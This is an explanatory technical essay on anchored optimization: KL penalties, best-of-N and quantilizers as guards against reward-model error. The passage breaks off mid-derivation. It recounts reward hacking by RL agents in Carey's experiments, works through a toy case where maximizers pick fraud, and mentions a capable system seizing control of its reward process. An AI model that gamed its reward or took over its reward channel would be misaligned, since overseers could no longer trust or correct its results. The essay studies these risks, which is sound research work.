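# How errors in learned behavior models and heavy-tailed reward errors weaken optimization anchored to human behavior

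## Optimizing a proxy while staying close to human behavior

Anchored optimization is a way of building an AI system that seeks a high reward while its behavior stays close to a reference, usually a learned model of how people behave. The most familiar example is the language model behind a chatbot. Developers first train the model to predict human text, then use reinforcement learning to train it to write answers that earn a high reward. In the second stage, they often subtract a penalty from the reward for drifting away from the model from the first stage. Developers hope to get the benefits of optimization without the strange behavior that hard optimization tends to produce.

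*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of this strange behavior, including a simulated humanoid that learned a bizarre gait when researchers rewarded it for walking, and social media systems that raised click-through but also affected people in ways no designer had sought. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) adds a video-game agent that got a high score in a race without completing the course. In each case, the designers' measure differed from what they wanted. This general pattern is known as Goodhart's law, which Marilyn Strathern worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

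Some notation makes the problem exact. Let V be the true utility of an outcome, meaning what the designers want, and let U be the proxy reward, meaning what they measure. The difference is the reward error X, so that

U = V + X.

Suppose that two answers both score 9 on U, but one is worth 9 and the other is worth 3, an error of 6. An optimizer that uses only U cannot distinguish them. Even a rare error can cause a problem. If a reward is accurate on all but one of a million answers, a search for the maximum over all of them will still select the overrated answer if its error is large enough.

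Keeping the optimizer close to human behavior is attractive because someone has checked the reward there. Developers typically fit a reward model, a network that predicts how people would rate an answer, to judgments of fairly ordinary answers. The error X is probably small for such answers, but nobody knows how large it is for answers unlike any that a person has rated. Kwa and colleagues describe the main purpose of the penalty as keeping the system in the region where the reward model's errors are small enough for training to help. They cite 2023 experiments by Gao and colleagues in which performance on the true objective began to fall once the system had moved too far from its starting point.

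Another, cruder reason to stay close to human behavior is that people mostly do not do catastrophic things. Cohen and colleagues require only that the people in question avoid the particular bad outcomes at issue, not that they be wise or good in every respect. An anchored system does give up the policies that score highest on the measured reward. Cohen and colleagues consider this partly desirable, since a sufficiently capable system might get near-maximal reward by taking control of the process that determines its reward.

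### Three distributions

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. For a language model, an action is a piece of text. Three policies matter here, and people often confuse the first two.

- The trusted policy, τ, is the real behavior of the people whom the system is meant to resemble.
- The reference model, β, is a learned model of τ.
- The optimized policy, π, is the behavior that results from seeking reward under the anchor.

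Developers would like to limit the distance between π and τ, but they have only a sample of what people did and cannot compute the probability that a person would have written a given sentence. They can compute that probability under β, so they anchor π to β instead. Whether this also keeps π close to human behavior depends on how accurate β is, especially on the outputs π comes to produce. Cohen and colleagues point out that training β to imitate τ typically makes it accurate only on average over the things people actually do. This average accuracy is weak evidence about the probabilities β gives to things people never do.

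### KL divergence

The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(π‖β) = Σ π(a) ln [π(a) / β(a)],

where the sum runs over all actions a. The fraction inside the logarithm is the density ratio, which is how many times likelier the action is under the optimized policy than under the reference model. KL divergence is thus the average logarithm of the density ratio, over what π does. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. Cohen and colleagues offer a helpful reading. Imagine an observer who watches the actions and wonders whether π or β produced them. If π did, KL(π‖β) is the average amount of evidence for π that the observer gets.

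Take a case with two outcomes, one ordinary and one rare.

| Chance of the rare outcome under β | Chance under π | Density ratio for the rare outcome | KL(π‖β), in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 | 50 | 1.61 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 2 | 500,000 | 6.21 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 1 in 100 | infinite | infinite |

The first row comes from 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.99), or 1.96 − 0.34. Reversing the order of the distributions gives KL(β‖π), which is only 0.64 because it averages over outcomes drawn from β, and β produces the rare outcome only 1% of the time.

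The last row shows the property that makes a limit on KL divergence attractive for safety. If the reference model gives an action zero probability, no policy within a finite limit can give it any probability. The third row is less comforting, because π produces the rare outcome ten thousand times as often as β does, with about a twentieth of the KL divergence in the first row. The divergence depends on the logarithm of that ratio, which grows slowly, and the average weights the logarithm by how often π produces the outcome. Whether it matters that π produces a rare outcome one percent of the time depends on how extreme rare outcomes can be.

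### Heavy and light tails

The tail of a distribution is the chance that a quantity exceeds some large value x. A quantity is heavy-tailed if this chance falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows, and light-tailed otherwise. In the definition Kwa and colleagues use, a quantity is heavy-tailed if the tail multiplied by e^(tx) goes to infinity for every positive t. Three standard distributions show how large the difference is: the normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the exponential with mean 1, and a Pareto for which the chance of exceeding x is 1/x² for x above 1.

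| x | Normal | Exponential | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 in 10 million | 7 in 1,000 | 4 in 100 |
| 10 | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ | 5 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 20 | 3 × 10⁻⁸⁹ | 2 in a billion | 1 in 400 |
| 100 | below 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰ | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 1 in 10,000 |

Doubling x squares the exponential's already small chance of exceeding x, but only divides the Pareto's by four. The normal and the exponential are light-tailed, and the Pareto is heavy-tailed. With heavy tails, a single draw can be far larger than all the others. When the sum of two such draws is very large, the most likely explanation is that one is very large and the other is ordinary.

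No real reward model is strictly heavy-tailed, because a model that accepts texts of limited length has finitely many inputs and therefore a highest score. Kwa and colleagues call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range. They worry about reward errors of this kind combined with small departures from the reference model that add little KL divergence, as in the third row of the KL table. They prove that proxy reward can then rise without limit while true utility stays no better than the reference model's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart.

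### Anchoring by penalty and by sampling

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, anchors by penalty. Developers collect human judgments of a model's answers, fit a reward model to them, and then train the language model to maximize

E[U] − λ KL(π‖β),

where E[U] is the expected proxy reward of π's answers and λ sets the price of divergence. At λ = 0.1, each extra nat has to bring in at least 0.1 of extra reward to pay for itself. The objective comes from control theory, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits its adoption for language models to Ziegler and colleagues in 2019 and to later work by Korbak and colleagues. The policy that maximizes it has a simple form, which multiplies β's probability for each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with U/λ.

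According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reference in practice is often the model after supervised fine-tuning, which trains it on example answers. The reward usually comes once, at the end of an answer, while the penalty adds up over each token (a word or piece of a word) as the difference between the two models' log-probabilities. Some developers also adjust λ during training to keep the divergence near a chosen target.

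Best-of-N needs no further training of the language model. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as drawing N independent answers from the base model and returning the one with the highest reward. If the base model produces a top-scoring answer with probability p, all N draws miss with probability (1 − p)^N. When p is 5 percent, twenty draws include such an answer 64 percent of the time, and sixty draws include one 95 percent of the time. Sampling from the base model also limits how far best-of-N can move from it. An answer that the base model produces once in a million tries can come out of best-of-20 at most twenty times in a million, however highly the reward model rates it. In general, the density ratio between best-of-N and the base model never exceeds N. A quantilizer, which samples from the top fraction of the reference distribution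 ranked by proxy reward, relies on the same kind of cap.

### What current training recipes do with the penalty

In 2024 Cohen and colleagues could write that all cutting-edge language models were reinforcement learners with KL regularization to a purely predictive base model. As a description of the recipes that developers have published since, this no longer holds. (For closed models it is hard to check either way, since their makers conceal many of the details.)

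The change came with reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. In *DAPO* (2025), researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong removed the KL term altogether. They argued that a model in this kind of training moves far from its starting point anyway, so the restriction "is not necessary". That argument is weak on its own, because the penalty exists to limit that movement. The stronger reason is that they also replaced the learned reward model, which they considered prone to reward hacking, with a reward of 1 or −1 according to whether the final answer to a mathematics problem was correct. If the reward error X is close to zero everywhere, the penalty has little to protect against. Their system scored 50 points on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, against 47 for a comparable DeepSeek model. It is unclear how much removing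 the penalty contributed, because their step-by-step comparison does not include that change.

A rule-based reward is still a proxy, though. *Euston* (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to judge mathematical statements true or false, with a reward of 1 for a correct label and 0 otherwise. Persuasive wording can't raise this reward, but a guess earns it half the time if the labels are balanced, and bad reasoning that happens to reach the correct label earns as much as a proof. The paper kept a KL term but reduced its weight to 0.001. It acknowledges that this leaves the model substantial freedom to move away from the reference model, so it treats its separate test of general capability as essential.

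*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps the penalty in its general training objective but varies the strength by domain. It reports that a weak penalty, or none, can give better results in domains such as mathematics. It also corrects the formula for estimating the divergence, because the older estimator could produce very large, noisy updates for tokens that were much less likely under the new policy than under the reference, and this destabilized training.

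Other developers keep the divergence penalty in full. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, notes that the penalty is used both in RLHF and in training reasoning models on checkable answers. *Pushing the Error Frontier* (2026), on agents that carry out long tasks, keeps a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model from the start of reinforcement learning and penalizes divergence from it throughout training.

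Recent work, however, keeps a KL penalty mostly to stabilize training and retain old skills, and less often to guard against errors in the reward. The evidence that the penalty helps with stability and retention is mixed. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that in small experiments with models trained from scratch, a standard algorithm collapsed under sparse rewards when the KL penalty was removed, although that penalty kept the model close to a recent snapshot of itself, not to a model of human behavior. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026), replay consistently prevented collapse at high learning rates, but a penalty toward the base model did not. On mathematics, models trained with the penalty also lost more of what the base model could solve than those trained with replay, though on coding they kept most of it. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*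 (2026) tested three penalty weights in mathematical training, and none matched its own method's combination of new skill and retained knowledge.

Other methods keep the penalty but update the reference policy during training. Huang and colleagues give a theoretical reason to do this. They construct a problem in which the base model finds the best answer at least one time in six, and prove that a basic training algorithm can make that answer exponentially rare even as average reward rises. Any penalty toward the base model that is weak enough to permit near-optimal reward is too weak to prevent this. They instead repeatedly reset the reference to the latest policy, as some published recipes already do. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, goes further and uses whichever recent checkpoint generated the training data as the reference, with no separate reference model.

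A moving reference limits the size of each step but not the total distance from human behavior, so for safety it is not equivalent to a fixed one. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that if every round of training reaches its optimum, ten rounds with the reference reset to the latest policy after each produce the same policy as a fixed reference with a tenth of the penalty. Real training stops short of the optimum, and in the paper's RLHF experiments, resets outperformed both a weaker penalty and a gradually shrinking one. The paper's explanation is that each reset keeps the policy near a region where the reward model was reliable in the previous round. A moving reference can therefore still offer some protection against reward errors, but it keeps the policy close to the last round's behavior, which may already be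 some distance from anything a person would do.

In DeepSeek's next release, the reference models had themselves been optimized for reward. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the laboratory first trained specialist models by reinforcement learning, with settings close to those of its earlier work. It then trained the final model to minimize a weighted sum of KL divergences from more than ten of these specialists. If a specialist has learned to exploit an error in its reward, its KL term pulls the final model toward the exploit.

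## What quantilizers and KL limits guarantee

Quantilizers and KL limits are the two main ways to limit how far an optimizer moves from its reference model β. A quantilizer limits the density ratio of each action, while a KL limit applies only to the average logarithm of those ratios. Both have proven guarantees, but they protect very differently against rare disasters.

### The quantilizer and its bound

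Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in a 2016 workshop paper while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. A q-quantilizer ranks actions by expected proxy reward, keeps those that make up the top fraction q of the reference distribution β, and picks one of them at random, in proportion to its probability under β. With q = 1 it imitates β, and as q shrinks toward zero it approaches a maximizer restricted to actions that β might take. MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, presents the idea as a formal version of satisficing, or settling for an option that is good enough.

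The bound takes two lines to prove. An action above the cutoff has probability β(a)/q, and an action below it has probability zero. If one action straddles the cutoff, it gets the remaining probability, which is at most β(a)/q. So for every action,

π(a) ≤ β(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. Then

E_π[c] = Σ π(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ β(a) c(a) = E_β[c]/q.

A 0.1-quantilizer therefore has at most ten times the expected cost of its reference model, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most a hundred times. The proof does not depend on the form of c, so the bound covers harms the designers have not thought of.

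For example, suppose that β chooses among four kinds of plan for raising a company's profits.

| Plan | Probability under β | Proxy reward | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary plan | 40% | 5 | 0 |
| Skilled plan | 9.999% | 8 | 0 |
| Fraud | 0.001% | 100 | 1,000 |

A maximizer commits fraud every time. A 0.1-quantilizer keeps only the skilled plans and the fraud, which together make up exactly 10 percent of β, so it commits fraud once in 10,000 tries on average. Its expected harm is 0.1, ten times β's 0.01, and its expected proxy reward is 8.0, up from β's 2.8. Nearly all of that gain comes from choosing skilled plans more often.

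### Why no other rule has a better guarantee

Taylor also proved that the quantilizer is optimal when the designers know only that the cost is never negative and what its mean is under β. Among all rules that keep the expected cost within 1/q times that mean for every such cost, none achieves a higher expected proxy reward than the q-quantilizer.

To see why, suppose that some rule π gives an action a* more than 1/q times its probability under β. Let the cost c be 1/β(a*) for that action and zero for every other. The expected cost is then 1 under β and π(a*)/β(a*) under the rule, which exceeds 1/q. So any rule with the guarantee has to keep every density ratio at or below 1/q. A quantilizer maximizes expected proxy reward within that cap by giving the highest-scoring action as much probability as the cap allows, then the next highest, and so on until the probabilities sum to 1.

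Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, also credits Taylor with a guarantee about true utility, and extends it slightly to proxies that can underrate actions by a limited amount. If the proxy never underrates an action, and overrates β's actions by at most k on average, then

E_π[V] ≥ E_π[U] − k/q.

Designers who knew k could use this to choose q. In the fraud example k is 0.01, and the guaranteed true utility is 2.8 for pure imitation, 5.6 at q = 0.5, 7.9 at q = 0.1, 7.1 at q = 0.01 and −1.1 at q = 0.001, so the guarantee weakens when q is either too large or too small. In practice nobody knows k, because nobody has seen the overrated actions that matter most.

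In MIRI's announcement, Taylor cautions that the guarantee depends strongly on the choice of reference distribution, and that ordinary quantilizers behave badly in repeated games and in situations where normal actions tend to have either very high or very low expected utility. MIRI also argues that quantilizers may escape a standard objection to satisficing, that building a maximizer and handing over the task is often a good way to reach a modest goal. If an action sampled from β would do that only once in a million tries, a 0.1-quantilizer does it at most once in 100,000.

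### The optimum under a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty maximizes J(π) = E_π[U] − λ KL(π‖β). To find the best policy, define

π*(a) = β(a) e^(U(a)/λ) / Z, with Z = E_β[e^(U/λ)],

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives U(a) = λ ln[π*(a)/β(a)] + λ ln Z. When this replaces U in the objective, the terms in β cancel and leave

J(π) = λ ln Z − λ KL(π‖π*).

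Only the last term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so π* is the unique optimum, with value λ ln Z. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes this proof. According to *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024), a hard limit on the divergence leads to a policy of the same form, with λ set so that the divergence exactly reaches the limit.

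Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, e^(U/λ) as the evidence, and π* as the posterior. They also explain that, without the penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on the single text with the highest reward, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. The penalty keeps the policy spread out, so it preserves fluency and variety as well as guarding against reward errors.

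The optimum's density ratio is e^(U/λ)/Z, so each additional λ of reward multiplies an action's probability, relative to the others, by e. Only the largest reward that any action can get limits the ratio in advance. The table applies different anchors to the fraud example.

| Policy | Chance of fraud | Expected proxy reward | Expected harm | KL from β, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.001% | 2.8 | 0.01 | 0 |
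| 0.1-quantilizer | 0.01% | 8.0 | 0.1 | 2.3 |
| KL penalty, λ = 20 | 0.13% | 3.4 | 1.3 | 0.02 |
| KL penalty, λ = 10 | 14% | 16.9 | 137 | 1.2 |
| KL penalty, λ = 5 | 99.96% | 99.96 | 999.6 | 11.5 |

At λ = 10, the penalized policy has moved only about half as far from β in nats as the quantilizer has, but it commits fraud more than a thousand times as often. It is also very sensitive to λ, going from almost never committing fraud at λ = 20 to almost always committing it at λ = 5. The example is unfavorable to the penalty because fraud's proxy reward is far above that of any other action, but an anchor is supposed to guard against overrated actions with very high scores.

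A penalty coefficient λ does not determine the divergence by itself, because the divergence also depends on how much reward the policy can gain by moving away from β. Since π* scores at least as well as β on the penalized objective J, its divergence is at most the gain in expected reward divided by λ. If rewards span a range of 10 and λ is 0.1, this bound allows up to 100 nats. Developers who want the guarantees of a KL limit therefore have to measure the divergence after training, or adjust λ to hold it at a target.

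### How likely a rare event can become

Suppose that the divergence does stay within K nats. How likely can the policy make some event that has probability ε under β? Call the event's new probability p. Sorting all outcomes into two bins, the event and everything else, can only lower the divergence (a case of what information theorists call the data-processing inequality), so

p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − ε)] ≤ K.

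The largest p that satisfies this is the worst case. A policy can reach it by raising the event's probability to p and scaling down the probability of everything else in proportion. A quantilizer's divergence is at most ln(1/q), so a quantilizer with q = e^−K is a fair comparison. For K = 10, it samples from roughly the top one in 22,000.

| Limit | Event with probability 1 in a million under β | Event with probability 1 in a trillion under β |
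|---|---|---|
| KL of at most 1 nat | 9.5% | 4.3% |
| Quantilizer with the same 1 nat | 2.7 in a million | 2.7 in a trillion |
| KL of at most 10 nats | 76% | 39% |
| Quantilizer with the same 10 nats | 2.2% | 2.2 in 100 million |

The right-hand column is the more worrying one for KL limits. Making the event a million times rarer under β cuts the quantilizer's worst case by a factor of a million, but only about halves the worst case under a KL limit. A slightly looser formula shows why:

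p ≤ (K + ln 2) / ln(1/ε).

The KL bound on the event's probability depends on the event's rarity only through its logarithm. Once the KL limit K reaches ln(1/ε), which is 13.8 nats for a one-in-a-million event, the policy may produce the event every time.

Best-of-N behaves much more like a quantilizer. Earlier work usually took its divergence from the reference model to be ln N − (N − 1)/N. Mroueh proves that this formula is an upper bound under fairly realistic conditions and exact only under stricter ones. Drawing 100 samples gives a divergence of at most 3.6 nats. A limit of 10 nats allows about 60,000 samples, and if the one-in-a-million event has the highest score, best-of-N selects it about 5.8 percent of the time.

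This protection can reduce the quantilizer's reward. The exponential form π* earns the most expected proxy reward of all policies with a given divergence, so a quantilizer with the same divergence earns at most as much. If the proxy is right about the very best actions, any shortfall in proxy reward is also a loss of true reward.

### Expected cost under a KL limit

A bound on the probability of one event is not yet a bound on expected harm, because a small probability of an enormous harm can still dominate the average. The formula for J supplies the missing bound. Put a cost c in place of U and write t for 1/λ. The largest possible value of E_π[c] − KL(π‖β)/t is then (1/t) ln E_β[e^(tc)], so every policy satisfies

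E_π[c] ≤ [KL(π‖β) + ln E_β[e^(tc)]] / t for every t > 0.

This is the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, and the t that minimizes the right-hand side gives the best bound. The bound is finite only if E_β[e^(tc)] is finite for some positive t, which means the cost must be light-tailed under β.

The exponential distribution (mean 1) and Pareto distribution (mean 2) from the discussion of tails show how much depends on this condition. In the last row, the designers know only that the cost is never negative and has mean 1 under β.

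| Cost under β | Worst case, KL of at most 1 nat | Worst case, quantilizer with 1 nat | Worst case, KL of at most 10 nats | Worst case, quantilizer with 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 3.1 | 2 | 13.6 | 11 |
| Pareto | no limit | 3.3 | no limit | 297 |
| Unknown, mean 1 | no limit | 2.7 | no limit | 22,026 |

For the exponential cost, the two kinds of limit are almost equally good. For the Pareto cost, even a KL limit of one nat doesn't bound the expected cost, because the policy can move a tiny amount of probability to outcomes so extreme that they outweigh everything else. The quantilizer's worst case stays finite in every row, but a bound of 22,026 times β's expected cost is of little use unless that expected cost is extremely small.

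When the tails are at least as light as a normal distribution's, the inequality becomes simple. If the cost has spread σ in that sense (the technical term is sub-Gaussian), then ln E_β[e^(tc)] is at most t E_β[c] + t²σ²/2, and the best choice of t gives

E_π[c] ≤ E_β[c] + σ √(2K).

With 1 nat, the expected cost can rise by at most 1.4σ, and with 10 nats by at most 4.5σ.

The same inequality also limits how much optimization can raise the proxy reward, since c can be that reward. In experiments by Bai and colleagues in 2022, expected reward during RLHF grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, a pattern that Korbak and colleagues had listed as unexplained by their Bayesian account. The inequality accounts for it. Mroueh shows that if the reward is sub-Gaussian under the reference model, no training algorithm can make it grow faster than a square-root law, so quadrupling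 the divergence only doubles the limit on the gain. If a reward keeps rising much faster than the square root of the divergence, that is some evidence that its tails are heavier than sub-Gaussian. Bounded rewards are always sub-Gaussian, but Mroueh considers boundedness unrealistic because most reward models end in a layer whose output has no built-in maximum.

### Whole plans and single steps

All of these guarantees depend on what counts as one action. An agent could quantilize once, over complete plans, or separately at every step. Quantilizing at every step is much easier to build because the agent never has to compare complete plans, but it loses most of the protection.

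Suppose a fraud takes 20 steps, β takes each step independently with probability 0.1, and each step scores in the top tenth of the options available at that point. Then β carries out the whole fraud once in 10^20 attempts. An agent that quantilizes with q = 0.1 at every step carries it out every time. Quantilizing raises the probability of each step by at most a factor of 10, but over 20 steps these factors multiply to 10^20. An agent that quantilizes whole plans with q = 0.1 commits the fraud at most once in 10^19 attempts.

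To keep the ratio for the complete plan at 10, a stepwise agent would need q = 0.89 at each of the 20 steps, which is close to plain imitation. A whole-plan quantilizer avoids that, but it has to sample about 1/q plans on average to find an acceptable one. At q = 0.1, it picks a random plan from the best tenth, so it probably won't be much more inventive than the people it imitates.

Stepwise quantilization is safe if the total cost is a sum of per-step costs and earlier choices do not affect later steps. The bound then applies to each step's cost, so the total expected cost is at most 1/q times the reference model's. In tasks where earlier choices do affect later steps, it is enough to cap how much more often the agent visits each state than β does, if the cost is a sum over states. Neither guarantee covers harms that arise from a combination of steps, such as a program that is dangerous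 only when all its lines run together.

KL divergence adds up over steps, so a per-step limit can look stricter than it is. A language model that averages 0.01 nats of divergence per token reaches 20 nats over a 2,000-token answer. That is more than the 13.8 nats needed to make a one-in-a-million answer certain.

### Is the assumption about costs fair?

The quantilizer's guarantee requires a cost that is never negative and has a small mean under β. Carey defends this assumption by arguing that a good teacher may leave something out of the instructions but must then show it in the demonstrations. For example, a person who forgets to tell a robot not to knock over vases usually doesn't knock any over while demonstrating the task. The argument is plausible for narrow tasks, where a competent performance has few serious side effects.

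Carey also derived guarantees under other assumptions about the proxy's errors. If the proxy can overrate actions only by a limited amount but can underrate them without limit, either pure imitation or outright maximization has the best guarantee, and a quantilizer in between has a worse one. If both kinds of error are unlimited, only exact imitation has any guarantee.

An extreme case helps explain this last result. Suppose that half of β's actions do a million units of hidden harm and the other half do a million units of hidden good, so that β is harmless on average. A 0.5-quantilizer might select exactly the harmful half, even though its density ratios would never exceed 2. Taylor's caveat about actions with very high or very low expected utility covers this situation. Consequential human decisions may be like this, since their long-run effects can be large in either direction without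 anyone being able to tell which.

Part of the difficulty goes away if designers count only the overestimates. Let X⁺ equal the reward error X where X is positive, and zero elsewhere. It is never negative, so every q-quantilizer satisfies

E_π[V] ≥ E_π[U] − E_β[X⁺]/q,

however much hidden good some actions do. The designers then need the average overestimate under β to be small by itself, with no credit for underestimates. In the example with hidden harm and hidden good, it is half a million. So the disagreement is really about an empirical matter, namely how much unmeasured harm ordinary human behavior already contains.

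Demonstrations of some jobs probably contain quite a lot of behavior that scores well without doing the job. If a company pays its support staff by the number of tickets they close, some of them will close tickets without solving the customer's problem. A model trained on their work learns this habit, and a quantilizer that ranks by tickets closed then selects for it. If one in ten tickets in the demonstrations is closed this way and these cases score highest, a 0.1-quantilizer closes every ticket without solving the problem.

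*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) studies a related setting, in which a safety score screens candidate answers and a reward then selects among those that pass. It separates two sources of risk: contamination, the share of passing answers that are unsafe, and amplification, the extra weight that selection puts on those unsafe answers. The paper proves that limiting how strongly the final policy concentrates on particular answers limits amplification but does not change contamination. If selection changes nothing, the chance of an unsafe answer equals the contamination. The quantilizer's 1/q is also a limit on amplification, and it multiplies the harm already present in β.

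### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a deliberately faulty proxy reward.

| Task | Human demonstrations | Proxy reward | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, a car in a valley | 901 | Position to the right | Speed in reaching the finish |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | 3,835 | Forward lean | Time before falling, plus distance |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Game score, minus a penalty for trapping the ball between bumpers |

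For each quantilizer, Carey trained a neural network to imitate only the top fraction q of demonstrations, ranked by proxy reward. The results cover q = 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, with five random seeds, although the description of the methods gives a range of 0.125 to 0.5. Carey compared the quantilizers with a network that imitated all the demonstrations and with a reinforcement learner that maximized the proxy reward.

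The reinforcement learners exploited the proxy reward in all three tasks, getting a high proxy reward but a low true score. The car stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball so that it bounced between the bumpers indefinitely. The quantilizers got a higher true score than the reinforcement learners in each task.

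The quantilizers did not consistently outperform plain imitation. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 substantially outperformed the imitator, but those with larger q barely improved on it. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The abstract's claim that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is therefore too strong.

The pattern also doesn't match the theory. Quantilization worked best in Hopper, where it had no guarantee. The guarantee applied only in Video Pinball, because the unmeasured part of the score there could only be a penalty. Carey points to two sources of error that the theorem doesn't cover: the quantilizers were trained on only a sample of human behavior, and the networks only approximated the distribution they were meant to imitate. The sample was probably a serious problem at small q, since the top 1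 percent of 380 pinball games is about four games, while in Hopper it is about 38 attempts.

These 2019 experiments are small and provide little evidence about language models, which can supply far more samples. They do support the modest conclusion that imitating the better-scoring part of human behavior is much safer than maximizing a bad proxy. Whether it also works better than imitating all human behavior depends on the task.

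### What each guarantee assumes

| Guarantee | Assumptions |
|---|---|
| A quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times β's | The cost is never negative. The cap applies to whole plans, or the cost is a sum over steps that do not affect one another. For the bound to be useful, β's own expected cost must be small compared with q. |
| A KL limit keeps a rare event from becoming likely | The divergence over the whole plan is at most K, and K is far below ln(1/ε). |
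| A KL limit bounds expected cost | The divergence over the whole plan is at most K, and the cost is light-tailed under β. |
| A KL penalty gives the same protection as a KL limit | E_β[e^(U/λ)] is finite, and someone measures the divergence that results. |

Every row uses probabilities and costs under β, so the guarantees apply to the trusted policy τ only if β matches τ closely, even where the probabilities are tiny.

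## How errors in a learned model of behavior weaken the guarantee

A quantilizer with q = 0.001 has at most a thousand times the expected harm of its reference model β. Developers want a limit relative to the trusted policy τ, because τ is the behavior there is reason to consider safe. The two limits would be the same if β were a perfect copy of τ, but no learned model is, and the usual way of training one allows the kind of error that an optimizer can exploit.

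### What training penalizes

Developers fit β to a sample of what people did. They adjust it until the sampled actions have high probability, which means minimizing the average of −ln β(a) over actions drawn from τ. This average, the training loss, has two parts:

E_τ[−ln β(a)] = H(τ) + KL(τ‖β).

H(τ) is the entropy of human behavior, or how inherently unpredictable people are, and no model can reduce it. Training therefore reduces KL(τ‖β), which averages over what people do, while the anchor limits KL(π‖β), which averages over what the optimized policy does.

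An average over what people do is very sensitive to omissions and hardly sensitive at all to additions. If people sometimes take an action and β gives it zero probability, the loss is infinite. Now suppose that β copies τ perfectly except that it moves a share δ of its probability onto behavior that nobody ever shows. Every human action then has probability (1 − δ)τ(a), so

KL(τ‖β) = Σ τ(a) ln [τ(a) / ((1 − δ)τ(a))] = −ln(1 − δ),

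which is almost exactly δ when δ is small. Moving 0.0005 of the probability onto inhuman behavior costs 0.0005 nats of training loss, whether that behavior is a harmless slip or a catastrophe.

Language models make one easily identified error of this kind. A fixed procedure splits each text into tokens in exactly one way, so other splits of the same text never occur in the training data. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that models still give every one of these splits some probability, and that even "Hello, world" has hundreds of them. The paper proves that if a share Z of the model's probability is on the correct splits, removing the rest lowers the divergence from the true distribution by exactly −log Z. This is the formula above, with δ = 1 − Z. The error is mostly harmless because a wrong split still spells ordinary text, but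 it shows that training on huge amounts of text does not bring a probability to zero even when zero is certainly correct.

Minimizing KL(β‖τ) would penalize additions heavily, because that divergence is infinite if β gives any probability to something people never do. But to compute it, developers would need to know how likely a person is to do each thing sampled from β, and they only have examples of what people did. They also can't find the error by inspecting the loss. A 500-token answer with a loss of 1 nat per token has a total loss of 500 nats, so an error of 0.0005 nats is one millionth of the total, and nobody knows H(τ) well enough to say how much of the loss is error.

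### KL divergence has no triangle inequality

π and τ can both be close to β in KL divergence and still be far from each other. Ordinary distance doesn't work this way, since two towns that each lie within a mile of a third are at most two miles apart. Cohen and colleagues prove that for any ε > 0, KL(π‖β) and KL(τ‖β) can both be at most ε while KL(π‖τ) is infinite.

The proof needs only one action. Let τ take it with probability zero, and let π and β both take it with probability p, where p is half of ε or one half, whichever is smaller. Then:

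- KL(π‖β) = 0, because the two policies are identical.
- KL(τ‖β) = −ln(1 − p), which is less than 2p for any p up to one half, and so less than ε.
- KL(π‖τ) is infinite, because π sometimes does what τ never does.

In this example the optimizer has not even moved away from β. An identity shows what goes wrong in general:

KL(π‖τ) = KL(π‖β) + E_π[ln(β(a)/τ(a))].

The anchor controls KL(π‖β). The last term measures how much β overestimates the probability of the actions that π takes. Training controls E_τ[ln(τ(a)/β(a))], which inverts the ratio and averages over the actions that people take, so it does not directly control the last term.

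The problem remains even when the divergence is finite. This matters because an infinite divergence requires a probability of exactly zero, and in a large enough population somebody will do almost anything. Suppose that people take an action once in a billion times and β gives it a probability of 0.0005. This error still adds about 0.0005 nats to the training loss. A policy that takes the action half the time, and otherwise behaves like β, is 3.1 nats from β and 9.7 nats from τ.

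### The corrected bound for a quantilizer

The quantilizer's guarantee is E_π[c] ≤ E_β[c]/q for any cost c that is never negative. To restate it in terms of τ, write [β(a) − τ(a)]⁺ for the amount by which β overrates an action, with zero wherever β underrates it. Since β(a) is never more than τ(a) plus this amount,

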